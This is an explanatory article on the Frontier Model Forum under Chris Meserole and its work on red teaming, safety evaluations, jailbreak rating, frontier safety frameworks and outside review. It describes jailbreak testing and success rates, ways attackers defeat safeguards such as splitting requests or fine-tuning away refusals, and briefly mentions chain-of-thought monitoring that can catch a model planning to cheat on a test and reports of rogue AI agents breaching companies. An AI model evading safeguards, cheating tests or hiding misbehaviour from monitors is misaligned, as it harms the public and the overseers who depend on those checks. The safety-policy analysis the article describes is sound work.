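# Chris Meserole and the Frontier Model Forum's best practices for frontier AI safety

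## Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum and what it publishes

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body through which six American technology companies develop common ways to test, secure and manage their most capable AI models. Chris Meserole, a technology policy specialist, has run it since October 2023. The Forum has since published about thirty briefs, reports and submissions to government. None is binding, even on the companies that pay for them. They still have some influence because developers were writing their own safety policies for about two years before California passed a law requiring such policies, and the largest developers discussed their approaches through the Forum.

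Meserole came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*, his background is in computational social science and interpretable machine learning, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. He had also organised an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security. The founding companies made him the Forum's first executive director. They announced the appointment in the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, along with a research fund and a first paper on red teaming, the structured probing of AI systems for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or security weaknesses.

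### How the Forum is set up

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, set out four aims, the last of which was to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The Forum has since dropped that aim and now gives itself three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. Its main concern is significant risk to public safety, especially from advanced cyber attacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Harms such as discrimination or lost jobs are outside that focus.

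The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization under US tax law, the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. These organizations may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures. He came close to doing so in the same testimony, when he advised policymakers to build on existing information-sharing channels instead of creating new institutions. He also called for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, which would make the Forum's own work easier.

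The Frontier Model Forum is a small organisation funded by member fees. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* puts operating revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, with somewhat more than half of spending going to programmes. Each member has one seat on the board that oversees Meserole. Four of the six board members listed in the report work in policy or public affairs. The other two are Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director for AI at Amazon's cloud division. The founders promised an advisory board with a range of outside perspectives in July 2023 and again that October, but the annual report doesn't list one.

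Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024. When Meserole named the members in June 2026, they were still Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) still put the number at six in October.

### Best practice, norm, standard and law

In the Forum's work, a best practice is a way of working that experts at several developers recommend. It becomes a norm once developers expect it of one another and criticise companies that drop it. A standard is a written specification from a recognised standards body, precise enough that someone can check whether a company conforms. A law is a rule that a public authority can enforce.

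The frontier AI framework has been through most of this process. This is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks, which capability or risk thresholds it sets in advance, and what it does when a model reaches one. Anthropic published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In November 2024 the Forum issued a brief on the components a framework should have. The brief was best practice, so a developer could have ignored it without breaking a promise or a rule.

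By then, publishing a safety framework had become closer to a norm. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies pledged to publish frameworks, and twelve later did so, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Twelve is twice the Forum's membership, so the expectation reached well beyond the companies that pay for the Forum. The strength of that expectation depends on what happens to a company that weakens or abandons its framework, which a count of publications cannot show.

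The standard is still unfinished. INCITS, a standards developer accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is working on it as project 594, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". In ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Meserole endorsed the project as a way to keep risk management in step with the technology. Company policies need some adapting before they can become a specification. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compared companies' frameworks with international risk management standards and found both common ground and divergence. It credited the frameworks with concrete mechanisms such as capability thresholds and triggers for evaluation.

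Three Forum members are meanwhile pursuing a second route. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The model is FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the companies hope to launch the body by early 2027, with rules on testing before release, incident reporting and certifying outside auditors. Those rules would count as standards in the sense used here only if someone beyond the three companies recognised the body.

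California legislated without waiting for a standard. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. As Rijo explains, this applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent. New York has adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds.

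The steps came out of textbook order, starting with one company's practice, followed by the pledges, the Forum's brief and then the statute. The formal standard was still in draft in mid-2026. The law therefore applies to documents that companies had designed for themselves. Much still depends on how California applies it, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

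### Which developers count as frontier developers

In 2023, the founders defined frontier models narrowly, as large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition covers only models more capable than any that already exist, so a model would lose the label once it existed.

The Forum now defines a frontier AI model more broadly, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, as measured by conventional benchmarks or by assessments of high-risk capabilities. It chose the broader definition to bring in more organisations that could contribute to its work.

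Suppose a Chinese laboratory trails the American leaders by six months and releases a model in December 2026 that performs about as well as the best American models of June 2026. It is a frontier model by the Forum's test because it outperforms the models already in wide use by December 2025. It stays one until about June 2027, when the American models it equals will have been out for a year. A model from a laboratory fourteen months behind would not qualify. Models that a company keeps in-house or offers only to selected customers presumably do not count in the comparison, since they are not widely deployed.

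California's compute test can classify the same model differently. A developer that gets close to the frontier with less computing power may fall short of 10^26 operations. One way to use less is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. xAI (2026), Elon Musk's AI company, notes in its framework that distilling a model's reasoning can reproduce advanced capabilities quickly and with far less computing power. The Forum's definition would cover a distilled model if it performed well enough.

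Having a frontier model is not enough for a company to join the Frontier Model Forum. The criteria in the Forum's *Membership* require applicants to publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier AI and disclose guidelines for evaluating and mitigating them. Applicants must show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that they support outside research. They must also take part in the Forum's workshops and commit to at least three years of funding. The criteria don't mention nationality, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek seems unlikely to join for political reasons. In his testimony, Meserole presents distillation by foreign rivals as a security threat to the United States and notes that others have accused DeepSeek of distilling American models.

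"Industry-wide" therefore overstates the reach of what the Forum produces. The "emerging industry consensus" it describes on a threshold for biological risk is among six American firms and the outside experts they consult. Other companies may adopt these firms' practices, but nothing requires them to keep them. xAI, which is not a member, listed the Forum's best practices, such as red-teaming protocols, among the references for its framework in December 2025 (xAI, 2025). The corresponding passage of the June 2026 version still cites NIST, the US standards agency, and an international standard for AI management, but no longer cites the Forum.

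The gap matters most for the risks that the Forum cares about most. Meserole told the subcommittee that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. Once a developer releases such a model openly, malicious users need not worry about safeguards at all. Perfect agreement among the six members would not directly affect that model, but it could make their own models harder to copy and give them earlier warning of attempts. To get that earlier warning, they signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

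### How the Forum makes its publications

Most of the material comes from four workstreams: biology, cyber capabilities, the security of AI systems, and frontier AI frameworks. The Forum has described the biology work in most detail. Biosafety experts from inside and outside the member firms met in bi-monthly working groups to discuss threat models, evaluations, thresholds and safeguards, which informed three briefs between December 2024 and May 2025. One brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those a developer should publish, those it should share only within trusted expert networks and those it should keep private. The Forum describes this scheme as preliminary thinking across its members.

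Outsiders also give their views at public events. In February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in France, the Forum held a panel on the components of frameworks and how to align them with global standards. But the companies hold the operational knowledge, and the annual report describes no vote, formal outside review or means of recording dissent. Such a process is well suited to finding out what several developers already do or are ready to do, but is less likely to produce a requirement that none of them would meet.

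The Frontier Model Forum mainly publishes issue briefs and technical reports. An issue brief is a short document that defines terms or records early agreement on one question. In a May 2026 brief, for example, the Forum distinguished information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which people often conflate, and made preliminary recommendations on each. A technical report is longer and explains how to carry out one part of a frontier AI framework. The Forum calls its report on capability assessments, the procedures for finding out whether a model could add to severe risks, a "snapshot of current practices". The Forum also comments on proposals from US agencies. Meserole's June 2026 testimony is the only congressional appearance it lists.

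The dated list in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* runs to July 2026 and holds 18 issue briefs and five technical reports.

| Year | Issue briefs | Technical reports | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 | Meaning of "red teaming" |
| 2024 | 7 | 0 | Measuring training compute, basic security, types of safety evaluation, components of frameworks |
| 2025 | 4 | 4 | Thresholds, capability assessments, mitigations, third-party assessment, biological risk |
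| 2026 (to July) | 6 | 1 | AI agents, distillation, monitoring of models' reasoning, incident reporting, cyber risk |

The early papers mostly dealt with terminology, because companies that meant different things by "red teaming" or "evaluation" could hardly compare results or agree on a threshold. By 2025 the papers were about the framework itself, and the Forum published four technical reports between April and August. In 2026 the Forum turned to what newer models can do and what others can do with them. That year's papers include a technical report on advanced cyber risks in February, a brief on adversarial distillation (large-scale distillation against a provider's terms of service) ten days later, and a brief on security for AI agents in June.

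The shift is not clear-cut, because the Forum was already writing about cyber defence in 2024, and its briefs on biology run from December 2024 to the latest one, which covers AI agents that use biological tools. The briefs also remain about as tentative as before. Eight of the 18 have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles, including three from the summer of 2026.

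## Testing models: red teaming, evaluations, jailbreak ratings and research funding

The Frontier Model Forum's work on testing has moved from defining terms in 2023 to proposing a scoring method in 2026. The Forum began with red teaming, which developers often cited as a way to make models safe without agreeing on what it involved. Its October 2023 brief, *What is red teaming?*, defined the term broadly enough to cover a developer's infrastructure as well as its models.

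Red teaming comes from cybersecurity, where a red team imitates a realistic attack to find weak points and learn what an adversary could do. AI red teams may do the same to a developer's data, infrastructure and applications. They also test the model itself, which can cause harm even if nobody breaks in. For example, they might ask a chatbot about nerve agents and see how much useful detail it gives.

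A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers put to every model and score in the same way. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for instance, introduced an index that combines five evaluations to measure how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Testers can easily repeat a benchmark and use it to compare models, but it covers only what its makers thought to ask. Red teamers can follow up on an odd answer and find a problem nobody had listed, but two teams testing the same model may find different things.

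### Four early exercises

The 2023 brief includes a case study from each of the Forum's four founders. Microsoft's describes two rounds of testing OpenAI's GPT-4 while the company was building it into Bing Chat. First, more than 20 specialists in fields such as law, security and engineering looked for as many problems as they could in the model without Microsoft's safeguards. More than 50 people then tested Bing Chat with its safeguards in weekly sprints. They found new risks even though they already had a list from the first round, which is the best evidence in the brief for testing the finished product as well as the model.

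From August 2022, OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals, in fields from chemistry to education, and gave them early versions of GPT-4 with and without the safeguards it was developing. The company reduced the risk in many of the areas they identified, but acknowledged that some risks remained and that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation.

Google DeepMind automated red teaming by using one language model to attack another, called Gopher. The attacking model wrote questions, Gopher answered them, and an automated scorer picked out the harmful answers. About 500,000 of the questions drew offensive replies, and they worked at least as well as questions written by people. The method can only find the kinds of harm that the scorer recognises.

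Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months in 2023 with biosecurity experts. It taught them to jailbreak its models, which means using reproducible techniques to unlock what the safeguards are meant to restrict. It also let them work without the usual monitoring. The models rarely produced expert-level knowledge in most areas, but did so frequently in some. Anthropic thought the biosecurity danger could become real within two to three years if developers did nothing. It described red teaming as "more art than science", and turned the experts' findings into repeatable tests.

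These accounts are useful descriptions of method, but they don't help compare the four companies, because each company described its own work, looked for different harms and chose what to report. Only Google DeepMind reported how many attacks succeeded, and it was counting offensive replies from a chatbot, which are little evidence of whether the chatbot could help someone build a weapon.

### How practice has changed

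Testing is now much larger in scale, and some of it allows comparison between companies. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 78 models and draws on 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions and tests models with them, so attacks found by red teamers can become part of a benchmark.

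One of its benchmarks measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. The rate is 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once within about 12 tries on the Google model and 50 on the OpenAI one. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may block the attacker's account first, but the possibility of repeated attempts makes a low rate per attempt less reassuring than it looks.

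The 2023 exercises mostly tested models in conversation. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) recommend testing a model the way attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs programs. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, because most people who ask for security help are defenders. Their guide, published by the data and testing company Scale AI, reports that the leading open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, gave harmful responses to 44% of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. The rate was below 16% for all the closed frontier models and below 1% for the best two.

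Under the Forum's definitions, running a fixed list of prompts is closer to a benchmark than to red teaming, although Scale AI reports the results in a guide to red teaming. People still use the term "red teaming" loosely three years after the Forum's brief.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, the White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies.

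### Recommendations for evaluations

Developers were choosing safety tests rather haphazardly when the Forum turned from red teaming to evaluations in general. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used in evaluations of leading models by March 2024. The Forum interviewed safety experts at its member companies, held workshops with them, and published six recommendations in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* in July 2024.

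Three of these concern the design of a test and the interpretation of its results:

- **Use experts in the risk itself.** A biologist should help to design a biology test and to interpret the results. Where scientists disagree about a risk, developers should consult a range of them and discuss the choices openly.
- **Test systems as well as models.** Users normally reach a model through a product with filters and other safeguards, so its behaviour may differ from that of the bare model.
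- **Consider marginal risk.** This is the risk that a system adds to what people can already do, for example with a web search. For some harms, such as bias, the absolute level may matter more.

The last recommendation requires a difficult choice of baseline. Suppose a new model explains a dangerous procedure exactly as well as a rival's model from three months earlier. Its marginal risk is zero compared with the rival's model, but may be large compared with a web search. If every company used the latest rival model as its baseline, risk could grow substantially over many releases without any single release looking dangerous. The Forum uses web search in its own example and asks for transparent discussion of the baseline, but it doesn't set one.

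The Forum recommends giving the model each task in several wordings, since a small change in a prompt can produce a very different score. It also advises developers to test both ordinary use and deliberate attacks, because attack tests alone would miss unintended harm.

The Forum suggests that developers publish some of their test questions and withhold the rest. Publishing the whole test helps outsiders check it, but the questions may leak into the training data of later models, and in fields such as biology they may themselves be dangerous. With partial publication, outside experts still have to trust that the published questions are representative.

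None of this advice specifies quantities, so two companies could both follow it even if one used fifty prompts and the other fifty thousand. In December 2024 the Forum said it would soon publish on related topics such as the depth and frequency of testing, but no title in its list of publications since then mentions that subject.

### Two taxonomies of tests

The Frontier Model Forum published two classifications of safety tests on 20 December 2024. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sorts tests done before a model's release by method and objective. The methods are benchmarks, red teaming and controlled trials, which compare participants who use an AI model with participants who do not. A companion brief applies the same methods to biology and also groups tests into four domains by what the testers want to measure.

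| Type of test | What testers want to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal capability evaluation | The most a model can do before its developer adds safeguards | Estimating what a thief could do with a stolen model but little computing power for further training |
| Safeguard evaluation | What the model or system still does with safeguards in place | Checking whether it gives out information that helps to create a novel pathogen |
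| Uplift study | How much the model improves people's performance | Giving one group a model and another only web search, then comparing their success at steps in making a pathogen |
| Biology: scientific knowledge | Whether the model knows general biology | Asking about biological facts and concepts |
| Biology: scientific reasoning | Whether it can do research tasks with many steps | Having it produce a literature review |
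| Biology: hazardous knowledge | Whether it knows what a given step towards a biological weapon requires | Testing whether it would help someone to evade export controls |
| Biology: automated processes | Whether it can carry out such steps itself | Letting an AI agent attempt a step in a virtual environment |

The distinction between the top two rows matters because a company that tests a model only with its safeguards on cannot tell whether the model itself is harmless or the safeguards are preventing harm. The company needs to know what the model can do without safeguards in case someone steals it or finds a jailbreak.

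The Frontier Model Forum also listed 18 publicly disclosed biology evaluations, without claiming the list was complete. Twelve used benchmarks, six used red teaming and six used controlled studies, with some using more than one method. Most of the public evidence in 2024 was therefore about how models performed on set tasks. Less of it was about what people could achieve with a model's help, which is more relevant to whether the model makes an attack more likely.

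Test scores alone are not enough to answer that question. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes assessments, carried out as part of a company's risk policy, in which developers analyse the scores in light of how an attack might unfold.

### Rating jailbreaks

Testers can find more jailbreaks than a company can fix at once. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable ones in the two weakest of four models it compared. Forum members also exchange collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members therefore need a way to decide which jailbreaks to deal with first.

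In November 2026 the Forum proposed a framework for rating jailbreaks related to cyber attacks. Under version 1.0, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score a jailbreak in four categories: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The combined scores determine its tier. The Forum aims to stop organisations from rating the same jailbreak differently, or from using limited resources on minor problems while a serious one goes unaddressed.

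The Forum gave no point values or cut-offs in its announcement. An earlier draft scale from Anthropic, with four similar axes, shows how such a calculation can work. In that draft, assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the scoring stops at 0. Assessors may raise the provisional level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

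Two hypothetical jailbreaks might both be public, easy to use and effective for many kinds of task, and differ only in what an attacker gains.

| Forum category | Closest axis in Anthropic's draft | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | Highest: greatly speeds up expert attackers | Zero: finds only what free scanners already find |
| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | Highest | Highest |
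| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | Highest | Highest |
| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | Highest | Highest |
| Level on the draft scale | | 4, critical | 0, informational |

The Forum's tiers may not match these levels, but A should also rank far above B under its categories. If a specialist had needed months to find A and told only the developer, A would score zero for discoverability, and its provisional level could then be lower until the technique became public.

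In this example, assessors are likely to disagree about how much B adds to existing tools, and a small disagreement could change the rating a lot. Suppose one assessor thinks that free tools already do everything B does, while another thinks B saves a novice a little time. On Anthropic's draft scale, the first gives zero for capability gain and stops, while the second gives a low score and then adds three high ones.

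Ratings also go out of date as those tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw when it became public in December 2021 would have been severe, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The Forum says it will keep testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect meaningful differences in risk. It reported no results on either question with version 1.0. Agreement is easier to check, since several assessors can rate the same jailbreaks independently. But agreement would not prove the ratings right, because the assessors could all make the same mistake about what real attackers find useful. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and will consult its members on which suggestions to adopt.

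Executives from five of the six members, all but Meta, praised the framework in the announcement. Hart Rossman, a security vice-president at Amazon's cloud division, said there had been no agreed method for judging how serious a bypass was.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likened the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to score software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* had already compared Anthropic's draft to CVSS. Anthropic published that draft on 30 June 2026, while it was restoring access to its Fable 5 model after a brief suspension over export controls. The suspension gives companies and governments a practical reason to want a common scale, since a dispute over how dangerous a model is can take it off the market.

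A rating scale is of little use for jailbreaks that nobody reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies. They want an industry-wide reporting system. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks, but it covers only Fable 5.

### Research the Forum wants

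In 2024, the Forum described the science of measuring AI safety as "relatively immature." It helps fund research through the AI Safety Fund, which began its first round of grants in April 2024. The Forum announced new grantees in December 2025. Meserole wrote in *Annual Letter from the Executive Director* that the fund had allocated more than $10 million in total. That is at least twice the Forum's operating revenue for the 2024 and 2025 financial years combined.

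Meserole's letter singled out one result of the funding, the Virology Capability Test, a new evaluation of what AI models can do in virology. The choice fits the Forum's focus on biological weapons and its biology group's 2024 plan to look for gaps in testing by comparing existing tests with the ways an attack might happen. Meserole reported no scores from the test, so his letter doesn't show what developers learned from it.

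In January 2026 the Forum published a brief on chain-of-thought monitorability, the extent to which people or software can detect misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Even when the answer looks harmless, this reasoning may reveal, for example, a plan to cheat on a test, but only if it reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

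## Frontier AI frameworks: risks, thresholds, safeguards and outside review

A company that knows what its model can do still has to decide whether to release it. Developers write frontier AI frameworks to settle as much of that decision as they can in advance.

The idea of a frontier AI framework was about a year old when the Frontier Model Forum took it up. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, but that November the Forum knew of only a handful. When the Forum introduced its series of technical reports in April 2025, twelve developers had published a framework: the Forum's six members and Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. In December 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, listed the same twelve in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

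The Forum wanted companies to implement their frameworks in similar ways, partly so that outsiders could compare the companies' assurances about safety. Such comparisons are most useful if two companies with the same evidence would make roughly the same decision. The reports describe a common method but allow different decisions at almost every step.

### What a framework contains

The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from November 2024, lists five components:

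1. Risk identification: the company names the severe threats it tracks, including CBRN weapons and cyber attacks, and explains how it analyses them.
2. Thresholds: it defines the capabilities or levels of risk that call for stronger safeguards, and gives its reasons.
3. Assessment: it describes how and when it will check whether a model has reached a threshold, for instance after every twofold or fourfold increase in relevant capabilities.
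4. Mitigation: it describes the safeguards it plans to apply at each threshold.
5. Governance: it explains who makes sure that the company follows the framework, and how the company can change it.

The most demanding commitment applies when a model crosses a threshold before effective safeguards exist. The company promises to take "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until it has those safeguards. In its summary table, the Forum words this more strictly, as a commitment to pause development or deployment if the remaining risk is too high. Under the looser wording, a company could keep training if it took some other action it considered appropriate.

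The technical reports explain how to put these components into practice. The report on capability assessments came out first, but a developer would start with the one on risks and thresholds, because the developer needs to define those before assessing a model against them.

### Choosing risks and setting thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report reserves frameworks for a narrow set of risks. The model should add to the danger beyond what equally useful tools, such as search engines, already make possible. The possible harm should be severe and widespread, and there should be a credible, even if unlikely, way for it to happen. It should also be fast or irreversible enough to leave little time to react.

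The Forum considers that three areas meet these tests: CBRN weapons, advanced cyber attacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. In November 2024 the Forum had seen no broad agreement on including autonomy, but seven months later it said a consensus was emerging. Every member's framework covered at least two of the three areas.

Within each area, developers use threat modelling to work out who might misuse a model, what steps an attack would take and where the model would help. One developer might worry about a small group without scientific training trying to make a known biological weapon. Another might worry more about trained biologists creating something new, because they could do more damage. The Forum found full agreement only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people, so the two developers could already be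 testing for different dangers.

Heron's developer must then decide how much help is too much. It could set a capability threshold, which describes what the model can do, such as guiding a novice through the hardest steps. Or it could set a risk threshold, which describes how likely or severe the resulting harm may be. For a risk threshold, it would need an estimate along these lines:

*added attacks per year = groups that try each year × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)*

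If two groups try each year and Heron raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, it adds one expected attack per century. With twenty groups, it adds one per decade. The estimate also assumes that Heron doesn't lead more groups to try. Developers have little evidence on any of these numbers, which helps explain why most set capability thresholds instead. These are easier to measure but less informative about actual danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, had already attributed the difficulty of setting thresholds partly to the poor understanding of AI risk.

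Companies normally apply two thresholds in sequence. A model that reaches the capability threshold gets closer scrutiny and stronger safeguards. The company then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In 2025, members' frameworks were vague about this second threshold. OpenAI asked whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asked whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. The Forum does not propose a number either. It argues that deciding how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits requires public debate.

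### Biological weapons and the baseline problem

The Forum's members come closest to a shared threshold on biological weapons. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that all six frameworks contain some version of a "non-expert uplift" threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy biological threats significantly more than other available resources do.

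The members' wording in May 2025 shows how much this leaves open. The comparisons for Meta and Microsoft come from the June report.

| Member | What the model would make possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert reliably produces and deploys a CBRN weapon | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
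| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources becomes much more able to cause mass casualties | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft, "critical" level | A low-skilled person develops and delivers a known CBRN threat | Currently available tools, including open-weight models |
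| OpenAI, "high" level | A novice with basic technical training creates a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |

The companies differ on who counts as a "non-expert". Helping someone with a general science education make a known weapon could meet Anthropic's threshold, but would count as "high" at Microsoft, one level below "critical". The Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant" uplift and that this makes companies' results harder to compare.

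The choice of baseline can matter even more. Suppose novices attempt harmless stand-ins for the relevant laboratory work. Ten percent succeed with the online resources of 2023, 30% with the best tools available today and 35% with Heron. Heron therefore adds 25 percentage points over the 2023 baseline but only five over today's tools. Its developer uses the 2023 baseline and concludes that Heron has crossed the threshold. Another company could use current tools, find no significant uplift and release the same model without further safeguards.

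The baseline also affects how large a study has to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 25-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 40 people in each group. To detect the five-point difference, they would need nearly 1,400. A company that used a current baseline and ran a small study would therefore probably miss a real effect.

Neither type of baseline is clearly right. A baseline fixed to a particular year gives a clear standard, but it becomes less realistic as other tools improve, and it may hold back a careful company while its rivals go ahead. A moving baseline reflects what attackers can already do, but it permits the gradual build-up of risk that the Forum calls "risk creep". One irresponsible release can also move the baseline for everyone.

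Some companies combined the two, using a fixed baseline for capabilities but leaving room to change their safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic measured capabilities against a 2023 baseline but could reconsider its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI had a similar exception, which applied only if it publicly acknowledged the change, confirmed that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk and kept stronger safeguards than the competitor.

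The Forum tentatively proposes that companies keep their standards at least as strict as the wider industry's and share enough about their safeguards to make this possible. That would discourage members from undercutting one another, but a company outside the arrangement could still lower the standard members have to match.

### Assessing capabilities

The novice study is a threat simulation, the most expensive of the three methods in the Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 report on capability assessments. Heron might never have reached that stage.

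A developer can start with a relative assessment, which compares a new model with an older one on mostly automated tests and takes a few days. If the new model is clearly weaker than one the developer has already judged safe, the assessment can end there. Otherwise the developer may carry out a bottleneck assessment, which takes a few days to a couple of weeks. It tests whether the model can overcome an obstacle that experts think currently stops attackers, such as a lack of laboratory skill. In a threat simulation, people or models work through a large part of a realistic but safe version of an attack.

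Suppose Heron does better than its predecessor on biology benchmarks, but a novice using it still performs below the level of a trained virologist in the bottleneck assessment. The report allows a company to treat this as evidence that the obstacle remains. Heron's developer goes on to a simulation anyway, because users often find better ways to prompt a model after its release. **Another company could reasonably stop at the bottleneck assessment and clear the model.**

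The Forum recommends using a version of the model with fewer refusals for such tests. It says most developers separate the people who assess a model from those who build it, and it recommends making someone clearly accountable for the final decision. Companies choose their own tests and decide which results trigger further work. They also choose whether to write down their methods in advance, which would make it harder to adjust the criteria after seeing the results.

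The report gives no agreed method for turning test results into an estimate of real-world risk. Simulations can understate the danger if they use too few people. They can also overstate it, because researchers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to find. Testing models one at a time can miss what an attacker could do by combining two of them.

### Safeguards

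Heron's developer now has to reduce the risk. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report on mitigations describes five types of safeguard and their weaknesses.

Developers can try to limit what a model knows, for instance by filtering its training data, but much dangerous knowledge is also useful to doctors and scientists. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo this. Automated classifiers can block suspicious requests and answers, although attackers may split a request into innocent-looking parts. Developers can also restrict who uses the model and what it can do, or help others prepare, for example by supporting better screening of DNA orders.

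The Forum recommends testing safeguards both separately and together. If 10% of attacks get past Heron's refusal training and 10% get past its classifier, 1% should get past both if the failures are independent. If the same trick defeats both, the figure could be close to 10%. The Forum also recommends giving testers at least as much access as the company expects real attackers to have.

The report doesn't specify which safeguards to use or how well they must work. Suppose 2% of serious attempts to misuse Heron still produce useful help. Its developer might consider this too high and limit the model to verified researchers, while another company might accept the same rate for its own model, release it to everyone and rely on monitoring. Both could claim to follow the report. A company that lets people download its model has fewer options, because it can't monitor every copy or close an attacker's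 account.

### Outside review

An outside assessor could challenge either decision. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), an assessor can confirm the company's work by repeating tests or checking its reasoning, test its conclusions with different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks.

These uses don't offer the same degree of independence. An expert who helps design a company's tests may improve them without judging whether the model is safe. Repeating a test can catch mistakes in how the company ran it, but not a badly chosen baseline. The Forum suggests that models near or beyond a threshold might benefit from independent testing as well as confirmation. Although its report is about third parties, the Forum also says that sufficiently independent employees can carry out open-ended assessments.

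The Forum recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", to complement internal work. Companies decide when to bring in assessors and how much access to provide, and the Forum advises giving them only the information they need. It notes that few organisations can do this work well and that they have no common technical standards. Their funding is also unsettled, and an assessor that depends on developers for income may hesitate to criticise them.

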